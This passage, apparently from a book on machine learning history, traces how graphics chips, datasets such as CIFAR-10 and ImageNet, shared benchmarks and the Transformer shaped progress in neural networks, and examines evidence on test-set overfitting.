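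She argues that the lottery continues. Capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to cope better with rotated objects, run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on chips optimised for standard neural networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) adds that hardware that holds back some ideas also speeds up work on those it suits. Researchers can influence the hardware too. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for new kinds of chip before the chips are widely available, which also gives manufacturers a reason to make them.

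In *Deep Learning Hardware*, LeCun (2019) agrees that the available hardware and software greatly influenced neural network research. But Hooker's cases are ideas that eventually succeeded and, as with Bourlard's examples, nobody has counted the failures. Hooker says it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The closest test is to run an old method on a new machine, as several groups did between 2006 and 2010.

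### Why graphics chips suit neural networks

Each unit in a network layer multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. If $W$ is a table (a matrix) of all the weights in the layer and each column of $X$ holds the inputs for one example, the whole layer's work on a batch of examples is

$$Y = f(WX)$$

where $f$ is a simple function applied to each number separately. When $W$ and $X$ both have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, their product has a million entries. Each entry takes 1,000 multiplications and about as many additions, and no entry depends on any other. A chip with hundreds of small processors can therefore work on hundreds of entries at once.

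Video game players had created a mass market for GPUs. To draw a picture, a GPU makes similar calculations for a very large number of points, so its designers devote most of the chip's area to arithmetic. A CPU uses more of its area to store recent data and schedule instructions. The Nvidia GTX 280, which two of the groups used, had 240 small processors.

To compute a convolution as a matrix product, the program first copies each patch of the image into a column of a matrix, which is called unrolling. In LeCun's first layer, the 64 patches of 25 pixels form a 25-by-64 matrix, and the 12 detectors form a 12-by-25 matrix. The product of the two contains all 768 outputs. Layers that can be computed as matrix products account for nearly all the computation. In a well-known image recognition network of 2012, they took 95% of the running time on a GPU and 89% on a CPU, according to *Why GEMM is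 at the heart of deep learning* (Warden, 2015).

### The first experiments on graphics chips

Early gains from GPUs were modest. Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006), in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, found that unrolling the convolutions and using a good library of matrix routines made their networks 2.4 to 3.0 times faster on an ordinary CPU. Their GPU version was 3.1 to 4.1 times faster than the original, so most of the speed-up was possible without a graphics card.

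GPUs were also awkward to program, because researchers had to express their calculations as drawing operations. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which let them write programs for its cards in a language similar to C.

Two years later, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) reported much larger speed-ups in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*. They trained deep belief networks, which learn from unlabelled data one layer at a time. Moving data between main memory and the graphics card was slow, so they kept all the weights on the card throughout training. The GPU was 12.9 times faster than well-tuned code on a dual-core CPU for their smallest network and 72.6 times faster for one with 45 million parameters. Training the larger network on ten million examples would take about five hours on the GPU and two weeks on the CPU.

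Raina and colleagues listed four earlier applications of deep belief networks, each with between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters. They could train a network with about 100 million parameters in roughly a day instead of several weeks. However, they measured only speed, so their experiments did not show whether bigger networks would make fewer mistakes.

By 2010, researchers widely believed that plain neural networks with many layers worked no better than shallow ones. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues tested the accuracy of such networks to see whether they really failed or just needed more training time. The question had been hard to answer because training them on a CPU might take months.

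"Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets for Handwritten Digit Recognition" describes five networks trained on MNIST with ordinary backpropagation and no convolution. MNIST's standard split has 60,000 digits for training and 10,000 for testing. The network chosen from the five had 12.1 million weights, took 114.5 hours to train and misread 35 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%. A GTX 280 graphics card ran backpropagation 40 times faster than a CPU, and training all five networks took about 15 days. On a CPU, it would have taken more than a year and a half.

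The best published results until then were 0.39% and 0.40%, both from more complicated methods. Cireşan and colleagues called their improvement significant, but by the formula in the first section, the standard error of a score near 0.35% is about 0.06 points, so a lead of 0.04 points could be chance. Their improvement over earlier plain networks is more convincing. A plain network from 2003 with a single layer of 800 units had an error rate of 0.70%, twice as high, and that gap is far too large to be chance.

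A year later, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues combined several such networks and reached an error rate of 0.31% (*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, 2011).

### Missing techniques

Another view is that neural networks also lacked essential techniques, so faster chips alone would not have been enough. The techniques usually cited are better starting values for the weights, better activation functions (the $f$ in the formula above) and regularisation, which is any method that discourages a network from memorising its training examples.

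Cireşan and colleagues drew their initial weights at random from a fixed range and used the same type of S-shaped activation function as LeCun in 1989. They did not use the newer alternatives to either, and they skipped pre-training, the layer-by-layer preparation that many researchers in the late 2000s considered necessary for deep networks. These techniques were therefore unnecessary for recognising digits once there was enough compute.

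Before every pass, the computer stretched, rotated and bent the training digits at random. This was a strong form of regularisation, because the network rarely received exactly the same image twice. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt had introduced the bending in 2003. Their plain network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) misread 1.6% of the test digits after training on the original images and 0.7% after training on bent ones. Larger networks on GPUs then lowered the error to 0.35%, so the technique and the extra compute each cut it roughly in half on this benchmark.

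Training on distorted images depended on faster machines, because the images are useful only if a network can train on a great many of them. Simard and colleagues noted that their hardware was about 30 times as fast as that used in similar experiments eight years earlier, and that they could now run hundreds of training passes. They suspected that some of the elaborate tricks in the older literature had arisen only because computers were slow. They thought these tricks had given neural networks a reputation for "arcane black magic" and slowed research.

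Digits are also an easy case. The deepest of the five networks, with nine hidden layers, had an error rate of 0.44%, no better than the 0.41% of a smaller network with four. This is consistent with vanishing corrections still handicapping very deep networks, though the difference is only three misclassified digits. Better techniques may well have been essential for larger images and deeper networks, but researchers could hardly develop them before they had machines that could train such networks.

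LSTM supplied the technique that recurrent networks had been missing, but it did not come into wide use until more than ten years after its publication. This counts against the view that techniques were the main obstacle.

### The ages of algorithms and datasets

The scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross proposed that data was the scarce input. In *Datasets Over Algorithms*, an essay published by Edge, he worked out how old the main algorithm and dataset behind each of six celebrated advances were at the time.

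| Advance | Algorithm | Age (years) | Dataset | Age (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Human-level" speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts | 3 |
| IBM's Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion words and symbols from the web | 0 |
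| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents, mostly reference works and books | 1 |
| Google's GoogLeNet recognises objects, 2014 | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
| DeepMind's system plays 29 Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | Arcade Learning Environment | 2 |
| Mean | | 18.2 | | 2.7 |

At the time of a breakthrough, the algorithm was on average 18 years old and the dataset less than three. Wissner-Gross concluded that datasets might have been the limiting factor. Good algorithms may often go unused until someone builds a dataset that shows what they can do. He thought a deliberate effort to create datasets might speed up breakthroughs tenfold.

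Much of the contrast comes from how he chose the dates. He dates each algorithm from the first proposal of its basic idea, although by his own description most of the systems used a later variant. Google's researchers designed the variant in GoogLeNet for the 2014 contest, so dating it from the variant would make its age zero. He dates Watson's documents, however, from their latest update. One of the sources, Wikipedia, began in 2001, and counting from then would make the collection ten years old and raise the average age of the datasets from 2.7 to 4.2 years.

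Some of the cases are themselves doubtful. Lippmann's 1997 comparison of machines with people contradicts the claim that speech recognition reached human level in 1994. Deep Blue relied on purpose-built chess chips, and Hooker mentions chess as one of the rare tasks for which companies would pay for special hardware, because beating a human champion brought prestige.

In the last two cases, ImageNet and the Arcade Learning Environment, the dataset was also the test, so no result on it could have been announced before it existed. People who build a benchmark also tend to choose a task that seems just within reach, so a success a few years later is likely regardless of what had been holding back progress.

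The six cases are all successes, and a fair test would include datasets that produced no advance for many years. It would also include hardware, for which Wissner-Gross has no column. When the digit record was set in 2010, backpropagation had been well known for 24 years and MNIST had been available for about 12, but CUDA was only three years old. By his reasoning, the graphics chip was the limiting factor. However, neither one example nor six is enough to settle the matter, and new chips appear so often that any record-breaking system is likely to use recent hardware.

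Wissner-Gross also suggested that, with the right datasets, existing algorithms and hardware might within a few years write long creative works and pass examinations meant for people. Language models later did both, but by then their developers had changed the data, the network design and the amount of compute.

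## Image recognition after CIFAR-10, ImageNet and graphics processors, 2009–2019

By 2009 researchers could train large neural networks on graphics cards, but still tested them mostly on handwritten digits. Photographs of everyday objects are much harder to tell apart, and no public collection of them was both large and reliably labelled. Caltech-101, one of the most used, had about 50 images in most categories. Two datasets from 2009, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, provided such collections. Between 2010 and 2017 the lowest error rate in ImageNet's annual contest fell from 28% to about 2%.

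### How people labelled the images

CIFAR-10 began as an attempt to give reliable labels to part of a larger image collection. In 2006 Rob Fergus, Antonio Torralba and William Freeman had gathered 80 million tiny colour images by entering nouns into search engines, but many of the results did not show what the noun described. Two years later Geoffrey Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Vinod Nair, at the University of Toronto, decided to label a small part of the collection by hand. Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez (2025), in *How small is big enough?*, trace the work to an August 2008 summer school run by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which gave the dataset its name.

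Each student took one class, such as "ship", and looked through the images found with that word or a narrower one, such as "frigate". The student kept an image only if people would probably name the class when asked what the image showed. Wages were the main expense. Students were paid by the hour, so they had no reason to rush. Krizhevsky's team then checked every label.

CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, 6,000 in each of ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Krizhevsky's page *The CIFAR-10 dataset* offers it as a free download of about 160 megabytes. The larger collection it came from is no longer available. Its creators retracted it because images gathered from the web may contain sensitive material, according to the UC Irvine ML Repository's *CIFAR-10* page.

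ImageNet was a much bigger project. Fei-Fei Li arrived at Princeton in 2007 and had an office next to that of the linguist Christiane Fellbaum, who had spent 20 years on WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning. According to Princeton Engineering's *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind unlocked*, Li set out to find about a thousand photographs for each of WordNet's roughly 20,000 noun categories. Few colleagues supported her. Olga Russakovsky, who worked on ImageNet as a graduate student, recalls that prestige came from building models and that most people saw collecting data as intellectually uninteresting.

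*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how ImageNet's images were collected and labelled. Search engines returned at most about a thousand images per query, so the team varied the queries and translated them into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, then voted on whether each image showed the right object. Some categories needed more votes than others. An image of a Burmese cat might need five, for example, while an image of a cat might need fewer. To set the number for each category, the team had at least ten people vote on a sample of its images and calculated how reliable a given pattern of votes was. In an independent check of 80 categories, 99.7% of the images were labelled correctly.

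By August 2014 ImageNet had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. Assuming two votes per image and two seconds per vote, people would have spent nearly 16,000 hours, or about eight working years, voting on these images, not counting the ones they rejected.

Li's team started an annual contest in 2010 to encourage others to use the data. It followed the common task method and took much of its design from an earlier contest, PASCAL VOC, which had 20 categories and fewer than 20,000 images. The ImageNet contest had 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. From 2011, the organisers kept the correct labels for 100,000 test images secret. Entrants labelled these images, sent their answers to a server and learned the results at the end. The winners and other innovative teams explained their methods at a workshop.

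A photograph may show several objects but has only one official label, so each entry could give five guesses per image. The top-5 error is the share of images for which none of the five guesses matches the label.

### A small dataset for trying ideas and a large one for confirming them

The ImageNet contest's training set has about 24 times as many images as CIFAR-10's, each with roughly 100 times as many pixels, as Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) point out in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* One pass through the training data therefore involves about 2,400 times as many pixels. If computing time grew in proportion, an experiment that took an hour on CIFAR-10 would take 100 days on ImageNet. The real ratio is usually smaller because networks for large photographs shrink them in the first few layers. Even so, the choice of dataset greatly changes $c$, the compute per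 trial in the first section's formula, and therefore how many ideas a group can try.

Krizhevsky's baseline convolutional network for CIFAR-10 had an error rate of 18%, or 11% when he also trained it on altered copies of the images. Another researcher, Jasper Snoek, kept the design behind the 18% result and used a program to search for better settings, such as how strongly to penalise large weights. This lowered the error to 15% without altered images. Such a search needs many training runs, so it is practical only when each run takes little computation, as on CIFAR-10.

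Yoshua Bengio told Souza and colleagues in an interview that work on CIFAR-10 had produced tricks for training deeper networks, which Krizhevsky then applied to ImageNet. Fergus told them that results on CIFAR-10 carried over well to larger datasets, and he was not sure that Krizhevsky's winning entry of 2012 would have happened without the smaller dataset. Bengio added that CIFAR-10 had about as many images as the digit collection MNIST, so researchers could reuse their network designs. A sister dataset, CIFAR-100, spread the same number of images over 100 classes, which made it much harder, and fewer people used it.

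These recollections are plausible and come from people who were there, but five of the seven interviewees had links to the institute that funded CIFAR-10 and helped fund the study. Souza and colleagues could not interview the dataset's three creators.

They also surveyed researchers who had mentioned the CIFAR datasets in their papers. Of the 295 who replied, 76% called CIFAR-10 very or extremely important for the development of deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers). About 90% rated its availability and the ability to compare results as very or extremely important reasons for choosing it. Almost two thirds had first come across it as students. However, fewer than one in ten of those invited replied, and people who chose to publish with a dataset are likely to think well of it.

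### Citations of papers that used each dataset

For a broader measure, Souza and colleagues counted citations of 28,393 papers published from 2010 to 2022 that used labelled datasets. They estimated a model of the form

$$E[\text{citations}] = \exp(\beta_1 D_{\text{CIFAR}} + \beta_2 D_{\text{ImageNet}} + \text{controls})$$

where each $D$ is 1 if the paper's title, abstract or keywords mention that dataset and 0 otherwise. The controls include the year, the field, and the numbers of authors and references. A coefficient $\beta$ means that papers with the dataset receive $e^{\beta}$ times as many citations as otherwise similar papers without it. The full model also treats papers that combine CIFAR-10 with other datasets as a separate group, which the table leaves out.

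| Citations counted | Dataset mentioned | Papers from 2010–2014 | Papers from 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In patents | CIFAR-10 only | +197% | +47% (weak evidence) |
| In patents | ImageNet | +161% | +7% (could be chance) |
| In research papers | CIFAR-10 only | +102% | +9% (could be chance) |
| In research papers | ImageNet | +81% | +47% |

Papers that used either dataset tended to receive far more citations in the early years. Later, papers using ImageNet kept their advantage in citations from other research papers, while those using CIFAR-10 did better in citations from patents. Souza and colleagues suggest that companies developing products value a cheap, familiar test more than a scientifically demanding one.

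The early figures are too imprecise to show which dataset mattered more. For patent citations, their standard errors imply 95% intervals of roughly +97% to +350% for CIFAR-10 and +30% to +423% for ImageNet, so the order could easily be the reverse.

The data do not show that either dataset caused the citations. A group that chose CIFAR-10 in 2011 was probably already interested in neural networks, which were about to become popular, so its papers might have attracted as many citations with another dataset. The data also leave out the process that Bengio and Fergus described. If a group tries 50 ideas on CIFAR-10 and publishes the best one with results on ImageNet alone, the regression counts its citations toward ImageNet only.

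The main estimates also exclude the 23 most cited papers, because their citation counts would outweigh the rest. One of them introduced ResNet, the winning network of 2015, and had 95,139 citations, equal to about a fifth of the combined total for the 28,393 papers in the sample. The regression therefore leaves out the kind of exceptionally cited paper that the argument about CIFAR-10's importance largely concerns. Souza and colleagues call their study "primarily descriptive" and suggest looking for cases where a dataset became available or unavailable for reasons unrelated to the research.

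### Winning error rates, 2010–2015

The contest's results show progress more directly. Most of the figures below come from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The 2011 figure comes from *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), and the 2013 figure follows from the winner's 89% accuracy, which Recht and colleagues report.

| Year | Winning method | Top-5 error | Cut from the year before |
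|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Hand-designed image features | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | Hand-designed image features | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Convolutional network | about 11% | about 33% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | about 39% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 47% |

Nobody entered a deep network in the ImageNet competition in 2010 or 2011. AlexNet was the only one in 2012, and it beat the runner-up by about ten percentage points. By 2014 nearly all entries were deep networks. AlexNet's lead over the runner-up is a more reliable measure of its improvement than a comparison with the 2011 results, because the organisers replaced 90 categories in 2012 with dog breeds, which are hard to tell apart.

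After 2012 the error fell by about 40% a year, roughly twice as fast as in the broadcast news tests of the 1990s. These gains were also much larger than chance differences in the choice of test images would produce. With 100,000 test images, the standard error of an error rate near 7% is less than 0.1 points, so even the gap in 2014 between GoogLeNet and the runner-up, which had an error of 7.3%, is reliable.

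A trained person has an error rate of about 5% on the ImageNet classification task, and ResNet was the first winning entry to do better. In 2017 the winning error rate fell to 2.25%, and the organisers ended the classification contest.

### From AlexNet to ResNet in 38 months

Convolutional networks had been used to read digits since 1989, but AlexNet showed that they worked on a task most vision researchers accepted as difficult. The design developed unusually quickly over the next three years, as several groups varied it, simplified it and made it deeper.

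Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton built AlexNet, whose results came out in October 2012. It had eight layers of weights and about 60 million parameters, some 6,000 times as many as LeCun's digit recogniser. The basic design was 23 years old, but they added ReLUs and dropout, trained on shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs, and wrote code that split the network between two graphics cards. One training run took five to six days.

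In 2013 the leading groups mostly adjusted AlexNet's design, such as by using smaller detectors in the first layer. Two larger changes followed in September 2014, 23 months after AlexNet.

VGG, from the University of Oxford, replaced large detectors with stacks of 3-by-3 ones. For a single input channel, two stacked layers cover a 5-by-5 patch with 18 weights instead of 25, and three cover a 7-by-7 patch with 27 instead of 49. The stack also applies the ReLU function after every layer, so it can represent more complicated patterns. VGG had up to 19 layers, but its simple design made it easy for others to reuse.

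Google designed GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network, to use relatively few weights. Each block of the network applied detectors of several sizes side by side and joined their outputs. This would normally have taken many weights, because every detector has to process all the channels (the separate maps of the image that the previous layer produces). In one block, 32 detectors of 5 by 5 applied directly to 192 channels would have needed 153,600 weights. GoogLeNet first condensed the 192 channels into 16, which took 3,072 weights, and the detectors then needed only 12,800.

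Adding still more layers did not work at first. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft found on CIFAR-10 that a plain network with 56 layers had a higher error than one with 20, even on the images used for training. Memorisation could not be the reason, since a network that memorises does well on its training images. Their solution, ResNet, appeared in December 2015, 15 months after VGG and GoogLeNet. Each small group of layers in ResNet computes a change to its input and adds it to that input:

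$$y = x + F(x)$$

If a group of layers does best by leaving its input unchanged, it only has to learn an $F$ of zero. The shortcut also helps corrections pass back through these layers during training. Backpropagation would otherwise multiply a correction by some factor $f$, but the shortcut makes that factor $1 + f$, so the correction survives even if $f$ is close to zero. He and colleagues doubted that vanishing corrections explained why their plain networks failed, because those networks already used batch normalisation, a technique from February 2015 that rescales the values inside a network and keeps the corrections at a reasonable size. Whatever the reason, the shortcuts let them train a network with 152 layers.

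| Network | Results | Layers of weights | Multiplications per image | Top-5 error in the contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | October 2012 | 8 | 0.7 billion | 16.4% |
| VGG | September 2014 | up to 19 | up to 20 billion | 7.3% |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 22 | 1.5 billion | 6.7% |
| ResNet | December 2015 | up to 152 | up to 11 billion | 3.57% |

The multiplication counts are for one network processing an image once. The contest entries used more because the teams averaged the predictions of several networks. A single AlexNet had an error of about 18%, and averaging five reduced it to 16.4%.

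### What each input contributed

Training data explains none of the improvement from 2012 to 2014. The winning error fell from 16.4% to 6.7% even though the organisers used the same 1.28 million training images and the same test images in all three years. AlexNet did need a dataset of that size, because a network with 60 million parameters can easily memorise the 20,000 images of the older PASCAL contest. Princeton Engineering, whose account draws on people who built the dataset, calls data the missing ingredient, but the contests of 2010 and 2011 had nearly as much data and produced no comparable advance.

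Graphics cards let AlexNet train in days rather than months, but their contribution to later improvements is harder to judge. One AlexNet run used two cards for five or six days, or about 260 GPU-hours, while a VGG run used four newer cards for two to three weeks, or between 1,300 and 2,000 GPU-hours. GoogLeNet made slightly fewer errors than VGG with less than a tenth of the multiplications per image. ResNet made half as many errors as VGG, also with fewer multiplications than the largest VGG network. These comparisons suggest that algorithms improved, though researchers needed compute to find the better designs. A later section covers attempts to estimate how much compute and algorithms each contributed.

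The shared test helped convince vision researchers of the value of convolutional networks. Bengio, Hinton and LeCun later wrote that most of the field had abandoned these networks until the 2012 contest. Three groups had by then used graphics cards to achieve large speed-ups or record scores on digits, but their results did not have a comparable effect. The 2012 win was much harder to dismiss because the margin was ten points, the labels were hidden and sceptics had entered the contest themselves.

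The contest also attracted researchers from more than fifty institutions in its first five years. Once nearly all of them were working on deep networks, they tried many variations at the same time and built on each other's work. ResNet, for example, used VGG's 3-by-3 detectors and a normalisation technique that researchers at Google had published ten months earlier.

### Frictionless reproducibility

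David Donoho, whose account of the common task method appeared earlier, has proposed that such bursts of progress come once researchers in a field share their data, share code that others can run, and compete in open contests. He calls this combination "frictionless reproducibility". Anyone can then download a leading method, rerun it, change one thing and see whether the score improves.

The timing of progress in image recognition roughly fits the view that hardware, data and benchmarks set the pace of research. The ImageNet data and contest were available from 2010, but the error rate fell by only 9% in the following year. It fell faster after code for training convolutional networks on graphics cards, including Krizhevsky's own, became public.

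Missing code can make a method hard to reproduce, as Recht and colleagues found when they tried to include Fisher vectors, one of the leading methods from before 2012, in a comparison. They could find no public code that reproduced the published results, so they wrote their own version, and its top-5 accuracy was 17% lower than the published figure. A group with a gap that large has little hope of detecting a one-point refinement to the method. For every deep network in the comparison, Recht and colleagues could use code that was already online.

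Souza and colleagues argue that a shortage of computing power, as well as training data, held neural networks back, and that open datasets could realise the networks' potential once computing power was no longer a major problem. On this view, sharing spread and refined a method that graphics cards had made possible. The results from 2010 and 2011 support this view, since an open contest with open data achieved little while everyone used hand-designed features. But those results are also consistent with Donoho's claim, because shared code for deep networks was still missing. The same people produced the code and the successful graphics-card network at almost the same time, so this case can't separate the two explanations.

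Easy copying also has drawbacks. It makes methods with good public code easier to improve than the rest, which reinforces what Hooker calls the hardware lottery. It may also draw researchers towards a few popular datasets, a concern discussed in a later section.

### How repeated use can spoil a test

Hundreds of groups tuned their networks on the same test images for a decade. If researchers keep every change that raises the score on one set of images, some of those changes will fit those images by luck and won't help on others. DARPA's organisers had supplied new speech recordings for each round, partly to prevent this.

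An extreme example shows how much reusing a test set can inflate scores. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and a team that knows nothing submits 1,000 sets of random answers. Each scores about 50%, with a standard error of 0.5 points, and the best of the 1,000 will score about 51.6%. The team can do much better by combining the sets. It reverses every set that scored below 50%, which raises the average score to about 50.4%, and then answers each question by majority vote. The small advantages add up, and the vote scores about 60%. On new questions the team would still get 50%.

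Nobody in image recognition did anything so crude, but a researcher who adjusts a network after each test score also uses information about the test items to shape the method. The gains from many such adjustments can accumulate in the same way.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

Recht and colleagues made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and scored old models on them. For CIFAR-10 they drew 2,000 new images from the same collection of 80 million, and two graduate students took the role of the original labellers. For ImageNet they took 10,000 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, uploaded at about the same time as the originals, and hired Mechanical Turk workers to vote on them. They compared the models' scores on these photographs with their scores on the contest's 50,000 validation images, which have public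 labels and which most researchers had used for development.

A model's error may differ between the old test set $S$ and the new one $S'$ for three reasons:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

$L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ are the errors on the two sets, and $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ are the errors the model would have on unlimited images collected the old way and the new way. The first difference on the right is the effect of tuning to the old test images. The second arises if the new images are harder, and the third is ordinary sampling error, which was at most about one point for the ImageNet set.

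All the models were less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and, with one guess per image, by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. On ImageNet, AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, a 152-layer ResNet from 78.3% to 67.0%, and the best model from 82.9% to 72.2%. With five guesses, the best model fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress.

However, the order of the models hardly changed. AlexNet was 64th on both sets of ImageNet photographs, and the top model only dropped to third. Recht and colleagues found that straight lines described the relation between old and new accuracy well:

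$$\text{ImageNet: } a_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,a_{\text{old}} - 20.2 \qquad \text{CIFAR-10: } a_{\text{new}} = 1.69\,a_{\text{old}} - 72.7$$

with accuracies in per cent. If the later models had owed their gains to tuning on the old test images, those gains would have shrunk on new ones and the slopes would be below 1. Instead, each point gained on the old ImageNet images came with 1.11 points on the new ones, and each point on CIFAR-10 with 1.69.

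These slopes are strong evidence that the ranking of methods was real, but they don't rule out overfitting. A harder test can by itself increase the differences between good models, especially on CIFAR-10, where the best model scored 98.4% on the old images and had almost no room to improve. This effect could mask some overfitting. Recht and colleagues also concede that tuning might have widened the gap between old and new scores by about the same number of points for all models, which would leave their order and the slope intact.

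They attribute the lower scores to the new images being slightly harder. To test how much the choice of images matters, they assembled three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same pool. In the version closest to the original, an average of 73% of workers had picked each image as an example of its class, and models scored 11.8 points lower than on the old images. With 85% agreement they scored 3.2 points lower, and with 93% they scored 2.1 points higher. All the images were correctly labelled. The 14-point range between versions is about as wide as the range in accuracy among all the convolutional networks they tested, apart from AlexNet and some small networks of similar accuracy.

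In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the new images that models misclassified most often as on the original ones. A model may therefore beat a person on one set of photographs and lose on another that the person finds no harder, which also weakens the claim that ResNet surpassed people in 2015.

Rebecca Roelofs, one of Recht's co-authors, and others looked for overfitting in more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. During a contest, Kaggle scores entries on one part of the test data. It uses a separate part only once, for the final ranking. The two scores were usually close, even though entrants had submitted many times. These comparisons avoid the main weakness of the ImageNet study because both parts of the test data are normally collected together. But most contests last only months, so they can't show the effect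 of ten years of tuning.

### Why the benchmarks held up

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, has offered an explanation based on what researchers pay attention to. He and Avrim Blum had earlier designed a scoring rule for contests called the Ladder. Under this rule, organizers announce a new score only if it beats the best so far by a set margin, and otherwise repeat the old record. In the example with random answers, a margin of two points above 50% would almost certainly keep all 1,000 scores secret, so the team could not tell which sets to reverse and would gain nothing from the majority vote.

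Hardt suggests that researchers follow a similar rule without anyone imposing it. They build on a method when it clearly beats the record and ignore most of the rest, so relatively little information about the test items gets into new methods. A ranking can also stay correct when all the scores are too high by similar amounts.

The analogy with the Ladder is imperfect because ImageNet's validation labels were public, so a researcher could score a network on them every day and see every result, including the failures. Another possibility is that the competing models may have been too similar to exploit the test in very different ways. Researchers trained them all by much the same procedure on the same images, and on CIFAR-10 the convolutional networks made many of the same mistakes. Recht and colleagues, who mention this possibility, found little evidence to favour either explanation. If similarity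 was the main protection, tests could become unreliable sooner in a field whose competitors use very different methods.

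## Transformers, scaling laws and tests at small scale, 2017–2022

By early 2017, image recognition ran on convolutional networks, which graphics cards process quickly. The leading language systems were still recurrent networks, which leave much of a graphics card idle. That June, a team at Google proposed the Transformer, a design that uses the whole card, and within about two years it was the standard for language. The models then grew so large that nobody could afford to test ideas at full size, so researchers came to depend on small experiments to predict the results of large ones.

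### Processing all positions at once

In a recurrent network, the internal state after token $t$ (a token is a word or part of a word) depends on the state before it:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the token itself. A GPU can't start on the fiftieth token until it has finished the forty-ninth, however many processors it has. It can work on several sentences side by side, but its memory limits how many.

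Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed this dependence. The Transformer computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares every query with every key to decide how much each token should draw on each of the others, and then averages the values with those weights:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

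Each row of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ belongs to one token, $d_k$ is the length of a query vector, and softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The formula consists almost entirely of matrix products, the operation GPUs do best. During training, the complete text is already available, so the network can predict every token at once, with a mask that hides later tokens from earlier ones. It has to work one token at a time only when it generates new text.

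For a sentence of 50 tokens, each represented by 512 numbers, a recurrent layer needs 50 sequential steps and, leaving out constant factors, 50 × 512² or about 13 million multiplications. An attention layer needs one step and 50² × 512 or about 1.3 million multiplications. Attention no longer needs fewer multiplications when a text exceeds 512 tokens, because the number it needs grows with the square of the length.

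The team tested the design on a shared translation task from 2014, with 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs for training. They scored the translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

| System | English–German BLEU | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (Google's GNMT) | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
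| Convolutional network (ConvS2S) | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Several ConvS2S networks combined | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer, base version | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big version | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

All the Transformers were trained on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. Training took 12 hours (96 GPU-hours) for the base version and three and a half days for the big one. The base version beat the ensemble of convolutional networks with about a twenty-third of their compute. On English to French, the big version reached a BLEU score of 41.8, also a record for a single model, but the base version scored only 38.1, below several older systems. Convolutional networks can also process all positions at once, so parallel training can't be the only reason the Transformer outperformed them.

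Because a run took 12 hours, the team could revise the design twice a day on a single machine. Vaswani and colleagues also credit a shared library, tensor2tensor, with "massively accelerating our research". Two of them built it, and it replaced the team's first code. The Transformer could be validated with almost no delay, because the data, the test and the rivals' scores were already public when the team proposed it. It also won what Hooker calls the hardware lottery.

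### BERT, GLUE and shared weights

Researchers also built on the Transformer quickly. In October 2018, 16 months after it appeared, Jacob Devlin and three colleagues at Google introduced BERT. They first trained a Transformer to fill in words they had hidden in ordinary text. This stage, called pretraining, requires no human labels. In the second stage, fine-tuning, a researcher continues training the model on a modest number of labelled examples for one task.

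A suitable test, GLUE, had appeared six months before, in April 2018. It combined nine tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and ranked entries on a public leaderboard with hidden test answers. BERT scored 80.5, a gain of 7.7 points over the previous best. By July 2019, 15 months after GLUE's release, the top entry had 88.4, above the human baseline of 87.1. A harder successor, SuperGLUE, had already come out that May. BERT at first trailed SuperGLUE's human baseline of 89.8 by nearly 20 points, but two systems passed that baseline in January 2021, 20 months after the test's release. Both human baselines came from briefly trained non-experts, so they did not measure the best that people can do.

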